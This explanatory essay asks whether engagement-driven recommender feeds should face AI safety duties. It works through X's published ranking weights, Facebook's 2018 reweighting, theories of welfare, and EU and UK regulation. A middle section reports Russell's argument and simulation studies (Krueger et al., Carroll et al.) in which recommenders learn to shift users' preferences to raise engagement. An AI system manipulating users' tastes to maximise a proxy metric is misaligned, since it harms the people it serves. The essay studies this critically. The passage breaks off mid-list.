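# Should recommender systems carry AI safety duties? User welfare and the regulation of engagement-driven feeds

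## How recommender systems rank content, and what a safety duty is

A recommender system selects and orders items for a particular person, usually by predicting what that person will do with them. Such systems rank posts on Facebook and X, and suggest videos on YouTube, films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Hildebrandt (2022) argues in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* that neither people nor institutions could find their way through today's volume of information without them. Most companies that run large feeds tune them to raise engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits.

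People disagree about whether that tuning is harmful and whether the law should respond with safety duties like those it places on other AI systems. Some researchers regard engagement-driven feeds as misaligned AI. Others would regulate the service around the ranking model, give users control over ranking, or leave ranking alone. Each position depends on claims about how a feed works, and X has published enough of its code for outsiders to follow its feed step by step.

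### From candidates to a feed

A service has too many posts to score them all each time someone opens the app, so it first gathers candidates. According to X's documentation (2026), its "For You" feed draws candidates mainly from recent posts by accounts the viewer follows and from posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow, which a similarity search finds across the whole site. The search uses two neural networks. One turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for every post. The system then retrieves the posts whose lists best match the viewer's.

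Recommender systems usually measure a match with the inner product, which multiplies the two lists place by place and adds up the results (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*). Suppose the lists had only two places, one for comedy and one for football. A viewer at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.72 with a comedy clip at (0.8, 0) and 0.18 with a football report at (0.1, 0.9). Real lists are much longer, and the system learns their dimensions, which have no names, from the training data.

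*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that this step yields about 1,700 posts per request in X's 2025 code. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts that are too old, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words.

Next, a model estimates the probability that this viewer will take each of a set of actions on each remaining post. X's documentation names fifteen actions, from liking, replying and reposting to muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the products:

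score = sum over actions of (weight × predicted probability)

That number is the ranking score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of X's August 2026 code, describes the corrections that follow, in order. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, but never below 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The system may lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, and it then spreads out posts that resemble one another. It selects 50 posts in order to show 35, because a last filter for spam, violence and similar content will remove some. Finally, the service inserts advertisements and may reorder ordinary posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable ones.

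Viewers' responses to the ranking become training data for the next version of the model. De Pasquale and colleagues describe two distortions in such data. People can react only to what the system has shown them, so a missing click may mean that they weren't interested or that they never saw the item. Items near the top also draw attention because of their position. A model trained on these records therefore learns partly from the system's own earlier choices.

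### What the weights decide

In an invented example, a formula ranks two posts using only likes and comments. The model gives post A a 0.20 probability of a like and a 0.01 probability of a comment. For post B, perhaps a provocative remark about politics, it predicts 0.05 for each. If a like has weight 1 and a comment weight 15, A scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 and B scores 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80, so B ranks first. With the same posts, viewer and predictions, a comment weight of 2 would put A first, by 0.22 to 0.15. The order flips at a comment weight of 3.75.

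Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts, from the weights, which are the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth. More data can correct a wrong forecast, but it can't establish that a comment is worth fifteen likes unless someone has first said what the feed is for. A firm can choose the weights that bring users back most often, but it is then making a value judgment when it decides to pursue return visits.

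Adding the terms up is also a design choice, and it lets plenty of one reaction make up for a lack of another. Li and Gao rebuilt Twitter's 2023 algorithm and simulated it on posts from the 2024 US election, sorting posts by the credibility of the sites they linked to. They tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them widened the exposure gap in favour of low-credibility posts. A different rule, which held a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations, cut the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8% at a strict setting. These results come from a simulation, and low-credibility posts in the data drew only about a third as many impressions on average as the others. Still, they suggest that the rule for combining the terms matters as well as the weights.

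### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook changed its ranking weights and then heard from its own staff about the consequences. From 2017 it counted emoji reactions, including "angry", as five times more valuable than a like, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). In January 2018 it introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said at the time that the metric would favour personal connection, according to Gizmodo.

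The Wall Street Journal later published the point values behind the phrase, as quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned thirty, with multipliers for how close the two people were. With these values, post B would outscore post A, 1.55 to 0.50.

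Facebook made the change while engagement was falling, but it also based the formula to some extent on what users said they wanted. The company had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reported from an internal document that respondents cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and that Facebook used the answers to adjust the weights for relationships.

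A Facebook staff member had warned that posts likely to collect emoji reactions would also be more likely to contain misinformation, spam or clickbait, and the company's data scientists confirmed the problem in 2019, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* summarises an internal report from the same year, in which researchers relayed complaints from political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India that the change to the feed's ranking had "forced them to skew negative". Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook in 2018 that the new ranking seemed to reward divisiveness.

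Parties and publishers have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own choices, though they were also well placed to see which posts spread. The data scientists' finding is stronger evidence, but it concerns the kind of content that attracted reactions, not how that content affected readers.

### The code that Twitter and X have published

Twitter, now X, first published part of its ranking code in March 2023. A predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Sol Messing called the release "highly redacted" in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. The weights file on GitHub had already changed once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*.

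A second large release of X's code in 2025 disclosed less about the values of its ranking weights. Bekavac and Mayer traced the feed backwards through roughly 615,000 lines of code and found thirty weights, all with a published default of zero, because X set the real values elsewhere. Outsiders could see which reactions the system predicted, but not which ones raised a post's ranking.

In January 2026, X published a new recommender system built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to the May 2026 documentation, X has dropped every hand-made feature, and the model works out relevance from each user's engagement history. On 13 August, the company added the working weights. That release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to TechCrunch's report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026) listed the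 main values in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The latest release came in early December. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each version with an AI model, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that several numbers had changed.

| Predicted action | August 2026 (Antipov) | December 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 20 |
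| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

The weights in the August code multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight has to be large to matter. Readers of the code quickly but wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct this.

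In August a reply had weight 5, so post A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and post B scores 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275. If the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report B, a penalty of 0.234 lowers B's score to 0.041, and A ranks higher.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the feed had once favoured replies and said that it no longer does. The drop in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 partly fits his account, but in August a reply still counted ten times as much as a like, and forty times as much on an original post between two people who follow each other. The December code also checks for labels on posts written to attract replies, and X says such posts earn no reply points. Mick could not confirm that this rule is live, because the last switch controlling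 it is not in the public code.

Publishing a recommender system's code has limits that publishing more code will not remove. Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot verify that the published code is the code that runs. And when a trained model does most of the ranking, its tendencies are encoded in learned numbers that nobody can read as rules, which is one reason for the scepticism in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*.

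### Why firms choose engagement

Messing describes Twitter's commercial incentive to make its feed engaging. People who find the feed engaging stay longer and see more advertisements, and their behaviour provides data for choosing better ones. Hildebrandt asks who any given recommendation is relevant to, since the advertiser who pays, the platform that profits and the person who scrolls may each want something different.

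Engagement is also convenient to measure. Every scroll is recorded within seconds at no extra cost, but there is no record of whether someone is glad a month later to have spent the evening that way. De Pasquale and colleagues mention research on longer-term aims such as satisfaction and retention, and cite sparse data and delayed feedback as the practical obstacles. Engagement therefore serves as a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. Firms do refine the proxy. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Finishing an article is arguably better evidence of interest than a like, but it is still a measure of engagement.

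Firms choose most changes to a feed by A/B test. Engineers randomly split users into two groups, give one group the altered version, and compare the groups' behaviour after days or weeks. Large groups make these tests very sensitive. Suppose each group has a million people who spend an average of 30 minutes a day on the service, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then about 3.4 seconds, so an average gain of nine seconds a day can be clearly distinguished from chance.

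If the firm keeps only the versions that raise engagement, hundreds of such decisions will push the feed towards engagement even if no engineer sets out to make it compulsive. The test leaves out effects that take a year to appear or that fall on people outside it. A firm can also track complaints or survey answers, but then somebody must decide how much engagement to give up to improve them. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes to Facebook's 2018 formula because he feared they would lower engagement.

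### Three accounts of welfare

Engagement serves users if it improves their welfare, meaning how well their lives go, as distinct from how much they do on the service. Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three families, a division that owes much to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Preference theories hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and most defenders mean considered preferences, those the person would stand by after reflecting and knowing the relevant facts. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

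If someone watches short videos until two in the morning, a hedonist has to count both the fun and the next day's tiredness. If the viewer had resolved to be asleep by eleven, and still endorses that resolution at breakfast, the evening went against a considered preference, however pleasant it was. A viewer with no such resolution has still lost sleep, which is a loss of health on an objective-list account. People can also prefer something that makes them feel worse. Reports from a war have that effect on most readers, and many of them want to read the reports anyway.

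Surveys of mood are evidence of welfare on the first account, questions about regret or what people would like to see on the second, and measures of sleep, health or time with friends on the third. Engagement data most directly measures revealed preference, meaning what people's choices suggest they want. This can differ from stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. Inferring welfare from revealed preference requires an argument on any of the three accounts.

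### What a safety duty requires

A safety duty is a legal obligation to find, reduce and monitor the risks of a system, beyond removing unlawful content. For a recommender system, it would cover how the ranking puts posts in front of people, including lawful posts, whereas a rule that a platform must delete a threat once someone reports it covers only that post.

Rules for AI systems vary between jurisdictions, but they usually combine some of the following obligations:

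- Before release, the developer assesses the risks: who could come to harm, in what way, how badly and how probably.
- It tests the system against those risks, preferably by criteria fixed in advance.
- It documents the design, the data and the test results well enough for a regulator to check them.
- It gives competent people the authority to oversee the system and, if necessary, to override it or switch it off.
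- After release, it monitors how the system behaves in use.
- It reports serious incidents to an authority, often within a deadline.

In a feed, the first three would naturally apply to a change such as raising the comment weight from 2 to 15. The firm would have to write down beforehand how the new weight might affect, say, teenagers or political argument, run a trial that measured those effects as well as watch time, and keep the results.

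Other duties on the list are harder to apply. X changed its weight for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, which makes it hard to say when a release happens. Nobody can review each ranking before a viewer sees it, so people would have to oversee the weights, filters and experiments instead. Incident reporting works far better for a failure with a date and a victim, such as a self-harm video that reaches a child, than for a slow loss of sleep across a million users.

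## The view that engagement-driven feeds are misaligned AI systems

An AI system is misaligned when the goal it pursues differs from what people want of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used social media feeds as an example in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on the risks of advanced AI. Russell and others who hold this view think that a feed tuned for engagement is very good at reaching a badly chosen target, which is a simple form of the fault they fear in more capable systems.

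A company might answer that its feed does exactly what it was built to do. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) accepts this, and uses "functional misalignment" to describe a system that works as designed but predicts and maximises behaviour that is a poor guide to what users want, need or value. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, 2019) proposes that an aligned recommender would serve what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. This standard is close to the considered preferences of the preference theory of welfare.

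### The argument in four steps

The argument begins with the use of engagement as a proxy objective. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, explains that most other measures a recommender could optimise are imperfect proxies too. If older people read more slowly, for instance, a system that counts reading time as interest will overestimate how much they liked an article. Lerman adds that the error favours quick emotional reactions over considered judgments. Such reactions are more frequent and more alike from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a model trained on behaviour learns them best. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) formally models a similar split between impulsive and reflective choice.

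The second step in the argument is that feeds affect a very large number of people. Russell wrote that feeds aren't particularly intelligent but still matter because they "directly influence billions of people", a passage quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms That Change Us*. People spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017 and more than a billion a day on YouTube in 2019. With Netflix added, Vendrov and Nixon estimated that such services take up roughly 100 million years of human time every year. If aligned feeds made that time 1% better, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% is a guess, however, and Vendrov expressed "very low confidence" that the numbers meant anything.

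Third, a proxy tends to get worse the harder a system optimizes for it, which is one form of Goodhart's law. Suppose that a video's power to attract clicks has two independent parts: how much the viewer will value the video, and how much its thumbnail teases. If both parts vary equally, about half of the top-ranked video's lead over the average video will come from teasing. A system that picks from 2,000 videos instead of 20 will find a winner with a bigger lead, and so with more teasing. The viewer still gets a better video than a random one, so at this point the proxy makes the feed less useful than it could be but does no harm. It does harm if teasing crowds out value, for example because video makers notice that teasing thumbnails rank well and put their effort into those. Lerman concludes that more data and more accurate models won't close the gap between the proxy and what viewers value,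 and may widen it, since they make the system better at maximizing the wrong thing.

The last step is the most disputed. A system that maximises clicks can show people what they already like, but Russell argued that it does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage at length. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, Russell wrote, so the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind to raise its reward. His list of consequences included the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

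### How changing a user can pay

A small calculation shows where the incentive would come from. At each step, a feed shows a user one item, which the user clicks with probability 0.3. The feed could instead start with an unappealing item, which the user clicks with probability 0.1 but which changes the user's taste so that they click each later item with probability 0.5. Over ten steps, the feed would collect an average of 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 clicks if it left the user's taste alone, and 0.1 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.6 if it started with the unappealing item.

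A system that chooses each item only for the next click compares 0.3 clicks with 0.1 and never causes the shift. Over two steps, both courses yield 0.6 clicks. Over three, causing the shift yields more, 1.1 clicks against 0.9, and it stays ahead over any longer period. Engineers often replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of a click for each step of delay. At 0, only the next click counts. For a user who never leaves, causing the shift yields more discounted clicks whenever the factor exceeds 0.5, so even a system that discounts future clicks heavily can have an incentive to cause it.

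These calculations don't measure whether the change was good for the user. The unappealing item might be a first jazz record, which the listener finds difficult but later loves, or a first conspiracy video. A system that scores only clicks has no basis for ranking one above the other.

### Two simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system built to look one step ahead would continue to do so. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step. A program that learns only from immediate reward should therefore keep defecting, and the ordinary version almost always did.

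The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies of the program in parallel, scored them at intervals, and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups of copies, the programs now often cooperated, although each one still learned only from immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate had better scores by the time the outer loop compared them, so it kept them.

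Their other simulation is closer to a feed. A recommender learns to predict which type of news article each type of user will click, and puts one type at the top. The researchers assumed that users become more interested in whatever topic they see there, and that those who dislike the top article use the service less. Over 20 runs, an outer loop that selected for accuracy made the predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the mix of users change faster. The audience typically consisted of a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The outer loop caused extra drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy in which they repeatedly moved each program to a different environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but failed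 in the news simulation.

The simulated users drift by design, so the experiment doesn't test whether real readers drift. It does show that selection from outside can bring out long-term strategies in a system that supposedly has none.

Russell worked on the second study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022). It proposes that a company should predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. The company would train a model on records of what people saw and chose, infer their changing preferences from those choices, and then simulate the same people under the new system.

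The method evaluates the predicted changes by testing whether the items people pick under the new system would also have appealed to them with two other sets of tastes: the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed from a random feed, which roughly represents having no recommender. A large gap in appeal flags the system for investigation. Developers can also build these comparisons into training, so that the system loses reward for shifting people's tastes too far.

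Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle, and it gradually shifted towards what the user expected the feed to offer. Users whose tastes lay in some parts of the circle chose less randomly, which produced more engagement. The table gives the average totals over a simulated run.

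| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, judged by starting tastes | Same items, judged by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over many steps | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system drove users towards one spot on the circle and gained 31% more engagement than the one-step system. Its users ended up choosing items that had no value by their original tastes. The one-step system moved users towards the same spot, but less strongly. Adding the penalty to the planning system largely prevented the shift, but cut its engagement by 30%, to about 8% below that of the one-step system. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

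Those figures come from a version of the test that used the true rules by which the simulated users changed. A company would have only a model learned from data. With such a model, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one, but the model overestimated how well the unpenalised system did. It put an unpenalised planner's total on the three measures at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

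The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they note that real settings may not reward it. They also write that nobody has yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Stray and colleagues cite six simulation studies, including these two, that found a polarising shift under different assumptions, and suggest that the effect could be robust. The agreement is some evidence for this, but a simulation can produce such a shift only if its designers let exposure change users' tastes.

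### Whether deployed feeds look far enough ahead

Most feeds in use resemble the one-step system. X's formula adds up predictions about a viewer's response to a single post, and *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) suggests that almost all platforms with personalised recommendations, including YouTube, Netflix and Amazon, rank in much the same way. Stray and colleagues describe most deployed recommenders as "myopic". Reinforcement learning, which can train a system to maximise reward over many steps, remains largely experimental in recommenders, according to De Pasquale and colleagues. But Facebook has at least experimented with it for notifications, and Carroll and colleagues point to its use at YouTube and Meta, where it improved real systems.

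Russell's picture of an algorithm that learns to modify the user's mind therefore doesn't fit the way most ranking models learn. The forum post that quotes him also argues that changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable would probably be indistinguishable from noise, and it would be small compared with the easy gain from showing people what they already like.

Defenders of the view can reply that the long horizon comes from the company's testing, even if the ranking model has none. Stray and colleagues describe product teams that monitor longer-term results and adjust the algorithm, typically to raise purchases, subscriptions or retention (the share of users who keep coming back). In the example above, suppose engineers compare two versions of a one-step feed, and one of them, through a quirk in its weights, shows the unappealing item first. After ten steps, that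 version has 4.6 clicks per user against 3.0, so the engineers keep it. Neither version planned anything, and the engineers may never find out why one won. Their A/B test played the same role as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

The mechanism is sound, but an A/B test can select only for effects that appear while it runs. If the engineers had stopped after the first step, they would have rejected the version that changes users. According to research that Stray and colleagues cite, users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a changed recommender, far longer than the usual test. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show that tests run soon after a change give biased estimates of long-term performance, because the mix of users is still changing. A/B testing is therefore likely to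 select strongly for habits that form quickly, such as checking an app every morning, and only weakly for slow changes in political outlook, which were Russell's main concern.

The company's choice of metric also matters. In the news simulation, a recommender could become more accurate by losing the users who were hard to predict. A company that measures retention would count those departures as a loss, so it would have less reason to use a feed that drives people away. It could still favor a feed that changes the users who stay.

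The return rate can also rise because the feed got better. In Tech Policy Press' interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray said that companies rank by engagement because it is good for long-term retention, and that it is "not universally bad for users either". Someone who works on Netflix's recommender commented on Vendrov and Nixon's essay that if recommendations based on what subscribers say they want led more of them to cancel, it would be unclear which feed was aligned.

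Still, a longer horizon doesn't make engagement a better proxy for user welfare. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) reports that most attempts to optimise recommenders for "long-term value" measure that value as retention or sustained engagement. In the ten-step example, the system gains from changing the user only because the horizon is longer. A company that replaced its one-step model with a long-term planner but kept engagement as the target could make the problem worse while believing it had become more responsible.

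Lerman's version of the argument rests on the feedback loop through which a system learns from its own earlier choices, so it doesn't need planning at any level. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, which ranked songs by unknown artists according to how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that happened to get early downloads rose up the list and drew more. A song's popularity varied widely between groups that had started under identical conditions, and its quality was a poor predictor. The ranking didn't model listeners or plan ahead, yet it weakened the link between what people chose and what was good. This evidence shows which songs became popular, but not whether listeners' tastes changed.

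Some proponents of this view have become more cautious in their claims about harm. Vendrov and Nixon originally blamed recommenders for damage to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. After the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed their sources, they added a note in 2021 conceding that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative". Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, also call the evidence mixed on whether feeds narrow what people see or gradually lead them to extreme material.

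The claim that companies optimize feeds for an imperfect proxy still holds despite these concessions, because it is based on how firms build and test their systems. Russell's stronger claim, that feeds have made people more extreme because extreme people are easier to predict, is still a hypothesis, supported by simulations.

### What holders of the view ask of the law

Regulating feeds as AI is an obvious step if they are misaligned AI systems, but the EU dropped a proposal to list the largest platforms' recommender systems as high-risk in its AI Act. People who hold this view mostly ask for other measures. Vendrov and Nixon mainly wanted research. They mentioned regulation as one way to give companies an incentive to adopt better metrics, and hoped researchers would build tools that policymakers could use to check a system's effects and guard against "specific and quantifiable notions of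 excessive harm".

In reply to the essay, Shah pointed out a difficulty with simply ordering companies to align their feeds. A system trained to predict people's considered judgments would have few examples to learn from, and might behave badly in cases unlike those examples. It might also remove everything that people enjoy but feel they shouldn't, leaving a feed nobody wants to use.

Stray and colleagues make no specific recommendations, because so many different products use recommender systems. They do identify gaps in the risk assessments that the EU was then planning for very large platforms. These assessments consider only harms and generally lead to changes after a company has built the system. They also discuss alternatives. A regulator could track chosen metrics, as environmental regulators do, although someone would have to decide what level is acceptable. Platforms could publish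 a log of ranking changes, with the purpose of each change and the data behind it. They suggest that experiments on the platform itself may be the only reliable form of audit for some questions, and outside researchers can't run those without the company's help.

Carroll and colleagues address their proposal to designers, but it would also fit into a duty to assess risks before release. A regulator who adopted it would have to decide which changes in taste count as safe. A random feed is a debatable baseline because it also influences people. A test that relies on a company's learned model could also pass the systems it is meant to catch.

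Others want the law to regulate what feeds optimise for. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, objects that current rules mainly require transparency and risk assessment and "do not mandate structural changes in AI-driven engagement strategies", and calls for legal accountability, oversight and user education. Lerman goes further and argues that "a fully transparent engagement-maximizing algorithm remains a misaligned one". For Lerman, adding terms for diversity or stable preferences to the ranking score would not be enough because the feedback loop causes the problem, so the law should limit the optimisation itself. Lerman does not say how much a feed may change its users before it crosses that limit.

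## The view that law should regulate the service and its design, not the model

Many lawyers and legislators would place a safety duty on the company that runs a feed, whatever technology it uses to rank posts. They think harm comes from the service as a whole. Imagine a fourteen-year-old still watching videos at one in the morning. The ranking model picked clips she would probably finish. But a notification had brought her back at eleven, autoplay started each clip before she decided to watch it, and the company earned more from advertisers the longer she stayed. A better ranking model would not change the notification, the autoplay or the company's incentive.

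People can hold this view whether or not they think of feeds as misaligned AI. If A/B tests can lead a company to favour a habit-forming version of a feed without any planning by a model, an inspector who examines only the model will miss the cause. A duty on the company also covers its tests and the metrics it uses to judge them, and it still applies when the technology changes. When X replaced the hand-made features in its old recommender with a transformer, a rule about those features would have become useless, but a duty to protect teenagers would still have applied.

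In May 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, blamed the risks on "business models that treat our children's attention as a commodity" (Malay Mail, 2026).

### The duty of care

Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former British civil servant, developed the idea from 2018 for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation. They compared a social network with a public place such as a bar or a theme park, whose operator chooses its layout and rules and owes visitors reasonable care. They also drew on Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to look for the hazards in their own workplaces and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable, instead of listing every dangerous machine. Inspectors check what employers have done.

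Under this duty, a company that runs a feed would measure the harms it can reasonably foresee, draw up a plan to reduce them, carry it out and then measure again, while a regulator checks whether the harms fall. Woods and Perrin thought the regulator shouldn't wait for conclusive research where the harm might be serious, since a service can change many times before a long-term study is finished.

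The comparison with a building is imperfect. A loose stair carpet benefits no one, but a feature that keeps one user up at night may help another find music she loves, and most of what passes through a feed is speech. *Regulating Recommending* (2019), by the Cambridge researchers Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, addresses the speech problem by separating hosting from recommending. A platform that hosts a video lets people find it, while one that recommends the video also picks an audience for it, usually for commercial reasons. The law can regulate the recommending and leave the video online, which restricts its maker less than removal would. Cobbe and Singh worried most about systems that recommend whatever users upload, as YouTube's does, and less about services that vet or produce everything they offer.

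The proposal is narrower than a duty of care, which can also cover features that do harm without recommending anything, such as notifications. Recent European laws draw on both ideas.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, puts its duties on feeds mainly in four articles.

**Article 27** requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender system: which criteria matter most, and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself. The article doesn't require a platform to publish its weights. A statement such as "We show you posts you are likely to reply to, because replies show interest" gives a criterion and a reason without revealing how much more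 a predicted reply counts than a like. The article also doesn't limit what a platform may rank for.

Article 28 goes further for minors by requiring platforms open to them to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security". It also bars platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, which is one of the Act's few restrictions on the business model. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from both articles.

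The media lawyer Stephan Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, calls the main duty in Article 28 very vague, and thinks the EU's aims became clearer only when the Commission published guidelines in the summer of 2025. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the guidelines are more than 60 pages long, and their measures include making minors' accounts private by default, adapting recommender systems to reduce exposure to harmful content, and keeping features that can contribute to excessive use off by default.

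The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, considers the guidelines the first regulatory framework to separate implicit engagement signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from what users explicitly tell a service by choosing preferences, giving feedback or answering surveys. This resembles the distinction between revealed and stated preference. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission (2026) planned to evaluate them within a year or so because technology and social norms change quickly.

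Article 34 applies only to very large online platforms and search engines. At least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact, they must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how their recommender systems affect these risks and keep supporting documents for at least three years.

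A company that wanted to introduce autoplay for teenagers would probably have to assess it before launch. The same test is harder to apply to ranking weights, which a company may adjust every few weeks. Each adjustment might fall short of a critical impact, but a series of them could change a feed considerably.

**Article 35** then requires these companies to reduce the risks they have found through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. It suggests some, such as changing the interface or testing and adapting the recommender system, but the company chooses its measures and must consider their effect on fundamental rights such as free expression. A platform can therefore respond to a risk of compulsive use with a screen-time dashboard or a switch for autoplay. Mbioh (2026), in *Social media addiction and the Digital Services Act*, objects that such options leave the engagement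 features on by default and leave users to deal with overuse themselves. The options are also least useful to younger teenagers and others who struggle to manage their settings.

### Children's feeds in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 grew partly out of Woods and Perrin's proposal, but Parliament replaced the single duty of care with many specific ones. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces them, as Slaughter and May's *Protecting children online* explains. Under section 11, a service that children are likely to use must assess their risk of encountering harmful content on it, taking its algorithms into account. Section 12 requires the service to take proportionate measures in its design and operation. The service must try to prevent children of any age from seeing pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to protect the age groups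 at risk from other material, such as bullying and serious violence.

Ofcom's code of practice, in force since July 2025, applies these duties to feeds. Services with a medium or high risk of such content should keep the most harmful kinds out of children's recommendations and make some other kinds less prominent. Large services should also let children mark recommended posts they dislike and adjust the feed in response. A company may take other measures if it can show that they meet the duty.

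Mbioh argues that British law addresses algorithms and features only when they amplify harmful content, whereas EU law also recognises harm from design itself. If a boy watches harmless football clips until two in the morning, Ofcom's measures on feeds give the service no reason to intervene, but under the EU Act his lost sleep could count as a risk. This slightly overstates the difference, because Section 11 also requires each service to assess features that affect how much children use the service, and gives automatic play as an example, so Ofcom has some room to go beyond content.

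### The KIDS Act proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is dated 17 September 2026. Two months earlier, an expert panel had recommended that platforms be required to prove their services are safe before opening them to children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children*. The proposal would make parts of the 2025 guidelines binding. It will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

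Dreyer explains that the Commission also had a constitutional reason to regulate design. Member states traditionally decide whether particular content is fit for children, because that is cultural policy. Notifications, default settings and recommender systems work in much the same way whatever the content, so the EU can regulate them under its power over the single market.

Under Article 9, companies must not design or run social networks and video-sharing platforms in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use" by minors. Galissaire lists the features it names:

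- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
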